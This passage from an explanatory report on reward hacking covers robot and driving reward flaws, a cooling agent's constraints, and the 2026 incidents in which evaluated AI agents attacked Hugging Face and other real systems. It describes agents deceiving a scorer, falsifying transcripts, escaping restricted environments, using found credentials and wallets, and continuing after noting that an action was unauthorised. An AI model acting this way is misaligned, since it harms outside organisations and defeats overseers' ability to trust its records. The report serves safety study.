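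With one training method, RL-ZVP, the arm shoved the pot in 5 of 25 real trials and made a clean placement in only 2. Deng and colleagues' method, which added a small bonus for avoiding forceful contact with other objects, produced no shoves and 6 clean placements. The bonus was small enough that every success still scored above every failure. A difference of five shoves to none would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

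### The wrong drawer

An exploit carries over more easily if it relies on a flaw in the measure and uses physically ordinary movements. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. Robometer gave low scores to attempts that achieved little but often gave high scores to ones that opened the upper drawer instead.

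In simulation, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have been pleased. The reason is that this kind of training makes an outcome more common when it scores above the outcomes it can replace. If $p(x)$ is an outcome's original share of attempts and $r(x)$ is its reward, its new share is proportional to

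$$p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its original behaviour. The arm began with about 17 percent successes, 14 percent wrong drawers and 69 percent other failures. Suppose the exponential factor is twice as large for either kind of opened drawer as for the other failures. The shares become 26, 21 and 53 percent, so the arm opens both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

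Luo, Xu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of completed tasks | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer's score after a correction | 18.3% | 10.8% |

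The gap between 24.2 and 10.0 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correction was to redraw each video with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place and then score it again, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

The usual test of a reward model, which compares a random success with a random failure, would have missed the fault. Robometer scored the success higher in 85 percent of such pairs, but in only 54 percent when the failure involved the wrong drawer, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Anyone using such a model should test it separately on mistakes that resemble success.

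### How many cases involve real robots

Apart from these two experiments, there appear to be few documented cases on real robots. The chapters on gaming in *AI Finds A Way* include only one case on physical hardware, the evolved circuit that became a radio. The fusion reactor whose magnetic coils came under strain was also real, but it was not a robot. The claw and the hide-and-seek agents existed only in simulation.

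In 2023, a colonel told a story about a "rogue" US Air Force drone that earned points for destroying targets and killed its operator, who kept calling off its strikes. He later said that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, so the story is not evidence of specification gaming.

The two robot experiments are good evidence that a faulty measure in simulation can lead to unwanted movement on hardware. But both trained the agent in a simulator and used laboratory arms that usually failed their tasks, so they provide little evidence about how often commercial robots game their rewards, or whether a robot that keeps learning after deployment would find new ways to do so.

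### Rewards that favour crashing

A driving agent needs a reward that weighs progress against safety, comfort and the law. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. They applied eight checks, most of which a designer can carry out without training an agent.

| Question about the reward | What Knox and colleagues found |
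|---|---|
| Does it pay for a style of driving instead of a result? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, and arguably in 2 more |
| Does it rank two trips as people would? | In 7 of 9 papers, a trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Have trained agents found a loophole? | No disastrous ones, but one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
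| Does it leave out something important? | No count, but a reward for progress alone ignores uncomfortable acceleration |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count, but penalties for collisions and for repair costs would overlap |
| Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved well? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described their process |
| Did the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

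Rewarding a driving style can backfire when that style stops being safe. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Repeatedly adjusting a reward is similarly risky because a reward that works with one agent in one setting may fail in another.

The check on risk uses an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 10 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. Its indifference point is one crash every 10 kilometres. If it crashes every 11 kilometres, it gains 11 points and loses 10, so it still does better by driving.

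Knox and colleagues calculate this by comparing a safe trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for each and $p$ is the chance of a safe trip, the agent is indifferent when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

For a 10-kilometre trip, a safe drive earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns $5 - 10 = -5$, and staying parked earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of a safe drive, solving $0 = 10p - 5(1-p)$ gives $p = 1/3$, so the agent would be indifferent between staying parked and taking a trip with a two-in-three chance of a crash. On a 30-kilometre trip, a crash halfway earns $15 - 10 = 5$ points, so the agent would choose a certain crash over staying parked.

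A designer who would accept at most one crash per million kilometres needs a crash penalty of a million points on this scale. With a penalty that large, an untrained policy, which crashes constantly, could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value during training. Even then, a single penalty would be the same for a scraped bumper as for a pedestrian's death.

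Several papers did not report how much reward their agents earned, so a reader can't tell whether frequent crashes came from a bad reward or from an agent that had not learned to maximise it. The survey covers research from 2021 and earlier, so it doesn't show what rewards, if any, robotaxi companies use now.

### What Waymo's suspension does not prove

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes a car trying to pass a patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

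The department called the incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The order covered only California, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets, according to the Technopolis article, whose headline suggests otherwise. Waymo's cars continued to run on city streets.

Waymo said it had complied with the order and was evaluating its performance, according to Technopolis News. A low overall rate of injury crashes would not contradict the department's finding, because the rate is an average over many kinds of driving, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone does not add to the number of injury crashes.

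An observer on the road could not tell whether the incidents were gaming, because other faults would look the same. A car that gained points for progress and lost none for entering a closure would drive straight in, and trying to get past a patrol vehicle could fit the same reward. As with the tenant's cold boiler, an investigator would need records of what the system detected and how it chose its actions.

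| Possible cause | What the car's records would show |
|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | The software took the closure for an open lane |
| Misspecified reward | It recognised the closure, but the stated objective scored driving through it highest |
| Misgeneralised objective | It recognised the closure and the stated objective scored driving through it badly, but a learned policy chose it anyway |
| Ordinary software fault | It chose to go round, but another part of the system failed to carry out the choice |

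The repetition after May suggests that the earlier repair was incomplete, but a car that misreads traffic cones would also keep making the same mistake. Without such records, the incidents are evidence of unsafe driving but not of a gamed reward. The public needed protection in either case, and the department could suspend the service before determining the cause.

### Cooling a building for less

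Building controls are a clearer case because engineers have published both the reward and the limits on the agent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. Their agent controlled the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water to a building's air conditioning. Its reward for each five-minute period was the negative of the plant's energy use, so an agent with no other instructions would do best by switching the plant off.

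So the team set 59 limits on the agent's actions, such as how it could set the equipment, and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as temperatures and water flow. Every five minutes, the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the limits on actions. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the later measurements for each combination. If $\mu$ is the average prediction for a measurement with an upper limit $u$, and $\sigma$ is how much the networks disagreed, the agent kept only combinations with

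$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how cautious it is. Suppose the water must stay below 7°C and $\alpha$ is 1. A predicted 6.6°C passes if the disagreement is 0.3°C but fails if it is 0.5°C. From the remaining combinations, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a margin for disagreement. When no action was safe, it handed control back to the building's existing rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

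The agent and the existing controller, which engineers had tuned for the trial, ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The agent used about 9 percent less energy on a university campus and 13 percent less at a site with shops, flats and a clinic. The survey counts the two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It excludes Google's better-known work on its data centres because the survey's criteria require a public primary source confirming the method. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues do describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres.

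Several things went wrong, though the main text of the paper describes no case of gaming:

- The networks at first ignored the agent's actions. They had learned from records of the old controller, which rarely varied its settings, so they could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand alone. Engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as it should.
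- Some limits contradicted one another and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that even the old controller broke them. The building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance.
- Sensors drifted, stuck at one value or gave impossible readings. Because the limits applied to measurements, a faulty thermometer could in principle let the agent break a limit without anyone noticing.
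- Switching a chiller on or off had effects that lasted for hours, while the agent's networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The team took that decision away from the learned part of the system and wrote rules for it.

The limits, the agent's short planning horizon and the experts who kept comparing its choices with the old controller's probably all help explain the absence of gaming. But the paper measures comfort by whether sensor readings stayed within their limits, not by asking the occupants, so it could have missed a problem that no sensor recorded.

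The reward also covered only the cooling plant. An agent could save energy there by supplying slightly warmer water, which might make fans elsewhere in the building work harder. Its score would improve even if the building's total energy use rose. Limits on water temperature reduce this risk. An owner can check for the problem by comparing the whole building's metered electricity use on days when the agent was in control with its use on days when the old controller was, at similar temperatures and demand.

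## Software agents with access to live computer systems

The cooling agent could change only the settings its engineers had given it. An agent that can run code and reach a network has far more options, and nobody has listed them. In 2026 several such agents broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to their tasks, mostly during tests of their hacking skills.

### From an impossible test to a real attack

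ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI model can attack software. Each task identifies a known weakness in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the benchmark on several models, with tens of thousands of agents. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

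Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe one agent whose assigned weakness could never have exposed the flag, because it affected only data that the rest of the program discarded. The agent left a request for help on an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's agents, and other agents found it and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

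Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents had obtained it. But some agents had read the benchmark's paper online, which led them to expect such a check, so they set out to deceive the scorer about how they had obtained the flag.

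One agent assigned hundreds of tasks. Some agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and others worked on replacing the programs with easier ones. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but would give the others useful information.

This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get records of other ExploitGym runs stored there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers. Hundreds stopped their other work to join in, and about 700 took part in total.

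According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

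Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about strange activity in its research systems. The agents had also been active in those systems and had been able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

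OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, and decided they did not need to stop the run. The agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

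### What the agents were trying to achieve

The two main accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating by looking up solutions as a primary cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

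The investigators did not have time to check these labels, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might show both a solution and how it scored. The investigators' account still fits the facts better, because OpenAI acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag. They had little use for a solution except to make it look as if they had obtained the flag honestly.

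The attack didn't raise the agents' scores, so a faulty reward in the July test can't explain it. The more likely cause is their training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. On this evidence, the training reward was misspecified, and the agents carried the resulting habits into the July test.

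The volunteers are harder to explain, because an agent that wrecks its own run to inform others is not maximising its own score. Many believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose, and one called its sacrifice "rational" for that reason. But agents also shared discoveries when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when they had a tool for it, and it believes that the habit spread to agents with separate tasks and no such tool. That would be a misgeneralised objective, because helping other agents earned reward in training when they were all working on the same job.

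Impossible tasks made all of this much more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside this group. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had given them more room to reason. More reasoning usually improves an agent's work, but when honest work can't succeed, it only gives the agent more time to search for something else.

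### Six days on site

Two of the three outside investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI planned to give them two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. This was too much to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided.

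About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on Sol itself, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and made errors they did not catch for some time. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no case of this.

These weaknesses affect the figures for motive, which depend on Sol's reading, more than the figures for how many agents took part. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The participation figures are therefore fairly solid.

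The agents had also tampered with evidence in at least 96 transcripts by falsifying the record of what a command did. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Anyone who relies on such records after an incident would want to know whether they do.

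OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it. The seven questions the investigators agreed to answer did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had wanted investigations of this kind to cover all three. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of the model's training. The investigators took no payment, and they state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

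Some readers objected that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, can edit the answers and decides whether to invite the investigators again. This is a good reason not to treat the report as clearing OpenAI of anything it doesn't discuss, but a weaker reason to doubt its contents, much of which is unflattering to OpenAI and goes further than the company's own account. Neither report prints the agents' full instructions, which matter for deciding who was at fault. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out this omission in OpenAI's report.

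### Other break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reports the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the same month, agents exceeded the limits set for them in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which disclosed the case in its *Incident Report*. OpenAI (2026) gives further details of that test and also describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. OpenAI has also opened a public page of misbehaviour reports, which had 19 entries by mid-October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

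| Agent | Task | What it did | Who was affected | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Take a flag from a fictional company | Attacked a real company with the same name and reached several hundred rows of its data | That company | 24 July, in Anthropic's review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Take a flag in another fictional setting | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems that ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials it took | 24 July, in the same review |
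| Anthropic research model | Take a flag from a fictional target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | That company | 24 July, in the same review |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | Break into three simulated networks | Took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet | Outside people and services, with no known harm | 28 July, three days after the test began |
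| OpenAI model, tested by Irregular | Find hidden information in a simulated network | Broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name | The website's owner | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI |
| OpenAI research model | A research task | Got round access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data | A government | October, for an incident in June |
| Model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | A task in testing | Paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not provided | The wallet's owner | September, for a payment on 26 June |

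In all three of Anthropic's incidents, the model initially believed that it was in a simulation without internet access. Its instructions said so, but an error in the set-up at Irregular had left the internet open. The models responded differently to evidence that this belief was wrong. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, recognised that the system was real, and continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic gives this reasoning as the general explanation for why the model continued, but it doesn't account for the other two runs.

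Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded once more that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic cautiously takes this as a sign that newer models behave better, but the evidence is very weak because there was only one incident per model and the scenario differed each time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

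AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not specify how they could use the internet. Schneier (2026) notes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, according to Out-Law News, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, much faster than OpenAI did in July.

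OpenAI's later disclosures are troubling mainly because of the delays. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI marked the hospital data case as critical, but did not name the government concerned. The agent questioned several times whether its actions were ethical, then went ahead. According to Forlini, an automated grader marked some responses in this case correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently penalise the behaviour.

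Two outside researchers searching the internet discovered another of these incidents, in which OpenAI agents had made 15,000 edits to a German wiki and turned it into a message board, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. When the wiki's administrator started deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent responded by making a backup whose title began with "ZZZ" (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). OpenAI already knew about the activity but had not published it because it considered the case similar to others it had described (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes its statement). Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not have required companies to disclose such events.

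*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's paper on its ROME agent, reports that a firewall flagged traffic from the servers used to train the agent. The team first suspected an ordinary security breach, then traced the traffic to the agent, which had diverted some of the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency at Alibaba's expense. No prompt had asked for this, and the agent was not undergoing a hacking test. The paper attributes the mining to reinforcement learning with access to tools, but does not show that it earned the agent any reward. The case is therefore poor evidence of specification gaming, though it is good evidence of an unwanted action.

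### How common lesser cases are

Companies that use agents for ordinary work are more likely to encounter smaller incidents than the break-ins that make the news. The commentator Zvi describes an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to post its results only to an internal chat service. The agent instead followed the instructions of the project it was working on, which said to submit results publicly, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had tried the same thing and given up. The agent did little harm to anyone outside OpenAI, but it crossed a barrier that its owner had deliberately put in place.

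Rates of serious cases differ widely between tests. Anthropic's three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, although both sets of results involve Mythos 5. AISI deliberately provided internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic searched many kinds of test for successful break-ins. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an agent would do anything similar in ordinary work, such as doing a company's accounts.

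METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to deceive somebody. Like earlier collections of anecdotes, this one can't show how often such behaviour happens, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Many cases must also go unrecorded, since a user has to notice the misbehaviour and report it.

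Automatic monitoring avoids some of that problem by checking sessions whether or not anyone complains. AiNews reports that OpenAI used a GPT-5.4 model to review tens of millions of its internal coding sessions. The most common kinds of misbehaviour it flagged were bypassing restrictions, deception and concealing uncertainty. It caught every incident that employees had reported, and some they had not. Comparing the monitor's results with employee reports is a useful check, but it can't reveal incidents that both missed. The sessions also came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work and permissions may differ from those of most customers.

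Even if only one session in 10,000 involved a serious attempt to get around a restriction, tens of millions of sessions would include thousands of such attempts. Whether those attempts hurt anyone would depend on what the agents could access.

### Whether the agents went rogue

Many headlines called these agents rogue, and the word has started an argument about whose fault the incidents were. One view is that the agents pursued the scores engineers had set for them, and that the engineers should have foreseen the result because they had set impossible tasks, left routes to the internet open and rewarded cheating in training. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio makes the last point in an essay that Forlini quotes: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack showed no sign of scheming,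 in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Schneier calls the agents' conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

The best evidence for this view is a later OpenAI experiment. It measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, first with the sparse instructions OpenAI uses in research and then with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100. It would presumably have fallen less if the model had a fixed goal of breaking into systems.

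Others reply that the agents knew they were exceeding their permitted scope and continued anyway. Their instructions limited them to the assigned weakness. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried.

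The same thing happened without a crowd of other agents. The model that paid from somebody else's wallet considered whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". In AISI's tests for cheating, Sol noticed the rule it was breaking at least half the time, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. The attack's set-up made it likely, but some agents under the same instructions refused to join. One looked at what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and left.

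This second view depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence. The tests with invented documents showed that a model can act on beliefs it never writes down, and a sentence of doubt may be only weakly related to what the model does next. Still, an agent that writes that an action is unauthorised already has that information, so telling it again might not help. Evidence from written reasoning may also become scarcer. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

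The agents may have had no secret goal, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, and still have knowingly broken a rule, as the agents' critics argue. The rewards explain why the agents tried so hard to pass, but that doesn't show that clearer instructions would have been enough, even on OpenAI's own figures. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of attacking an outside system, about 100 would be expected to do so. If better instructions cut that chance by a factor of 100, the expected number falls to one, and there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one agent attacks. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

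OpenAI's experiment also changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so it can't isolate the effect of the wording. Even when an instruction is clear, an agent can follow others it encounters while working. The research agent that published its results was told to post them only internally, but it followed the project's instructions instead.

A better test would rerun the research model on the July tasks in a sealed environment, varying the wording of the limits, the share of impossible tasks, and the presence of other agents one at a time. If clear wording alone stopped the attacks, the engineers' instructions would be the main cause. If agents kept attacking after acknowledging a clear limit, the cause would be what training had taught them to do with limits. No outsider can run this test, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

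## Correcting the objective and limiting what the agent can do

OpenAI had never released its research model to customers, so it could withdraw the model. Owners whose agent already handles repairs or refunds usually need the work to continue, so they have to correct or restrict the agent. A correction can change the reward, how hard the agent searches, or what training teaches it. Restrictions limit the damage an agent can do while its objective is still wrong.

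### Repairing the scorer and the environment

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the unwanted behaviour. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained an agent to repair software and rewarded it whenever its repair passed a set of tests. The team had already deleted later versions of each project, which would have revealed the official repair, and had cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The agent still found finished solutions elsewhere, though in only 4.3 percent of runs. Of those runs, 72 percent passed, compared with 60 percent overall, so training could reinforce the habit.

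The team then added a monitor that checked each run's commands, files and network traffic for known forms of cheating and reduced the reward when it found any. During training, an AI reviewer searched recent runs for new forms of cheating to add to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without detected cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
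| Passed with detected cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A manager who saw only the last row would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse.

The same monitor both penalised cheating and counted it, so any trick missing from its list would be counted as honest work in the first row. Byrd's spoofing detector had the same weakness. The 20-point gain is large enough that much of it is probably real, but people would have to read a random sample of the passing runs to find out how much.

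Closing known loopholes often leads agents to new ones. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that had lost their links to the original online projects and learned to restore the links or download the projects again. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the developers didn't want to cut it off completely. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a project's address with a downloading tool, and told the agent why. They read through the runs afterwards and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

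Other developers check their repairs more aggressively. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers had an agent look for ways to cheat, blocked the ones it found, and ran it again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring each repair in a separate environment, so that changes an agent makes to its own environment can't affect the tests. A business could similarly ask an employee to try to cheat the new measure before the agent can.

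Telling a model not to cheat is easier than correcting its objective, but less reliable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a ban in the training instructions delayed and reduced cheating in four small models but didn't prevent it. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and carry on cheating.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

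Designers often add small rewards for progress when success is too rare to learn from, but an agent can exploit these rewards without getting closer to success. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

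Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\varphi(s)$, its potential, which is higher the closer the situation is to success. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s),$$

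where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's reward. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding 3 metres closer earns 3 points and riding 3 metres away loses 3, so a full circle earns nothing.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the hints over a whole episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0).$$

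Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of the final situation to zero, only $-\varphi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends on where the agent started, which the agent can't change. The hints therefore shift every policy's total by the same amount and don't change how the policies rank.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with these hints makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no hints but starts with the potentials in its table of estimates. The hints are in effect a first guess, which experience can correct.

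But the theorem preserves the best policy under whatever reward the designer started with, even a bad one. If the boat in CoastRunners is rewarded with the game's points, adding a potential for progress round the course would still leave circling in the lagoon as the best policy. Shaping would help only a designer who had already switched to rewarding the finish. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have gone without the theorem's guarantee, relying on simpler hints that can change the best policy.

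### Forbidding the known tricks

A designer who knows how an agent cheats can penalise or prohibit those actions. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tried this on a simulated robot in a grid of 25 squares, with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that counted squares without visible dirt, so covering a patch earned the same reward as taking it to the bin. After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two patches and took none to the bin.

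Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 points if it was still carrying a load when the episode ended. Each trick gained only 1 point on the sensor, so using either one now lowered the robot's total score. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads. Osei writes that it had also stopped abandoning dirt, but the accounts for the same run include one load that it picked up and never delivered.

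This is a small result. It comes from one final run on one fixed layout, and the retrained robot had also trained for longer and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit. The more interesting part is the accounting. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still on board, which means that

$$\text{gain on the sensor} = \text{loads delivered} + \text{tricks used}.$$

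If the designer made it impossible for the robot to use more than one trick per episode, a gain of 4 on the sensor would prove that it had delivered at least three loads. A penalty for using tricks can't guarantee this, because an agent may still use more of them if the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

Having built the environment, Osei could list every trick, but in most real work nobody can list them all. *Correlated Proxies* remarks that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints, as the cooling agent's engineers found.

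Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can respect every constraint and still game its reward. Singha's alternative reduces the reward wherever the agent's own estimates disagree with one another or human judges disagree about the score, and it doesn't require a list of tricks. In small simulated tests with simulated judges, it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent. The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where people or models are unsure of it. It would not have caught the robot hand's fake grasps, which could have fooled every judge in the same way.

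### Staying close to a trusted policy

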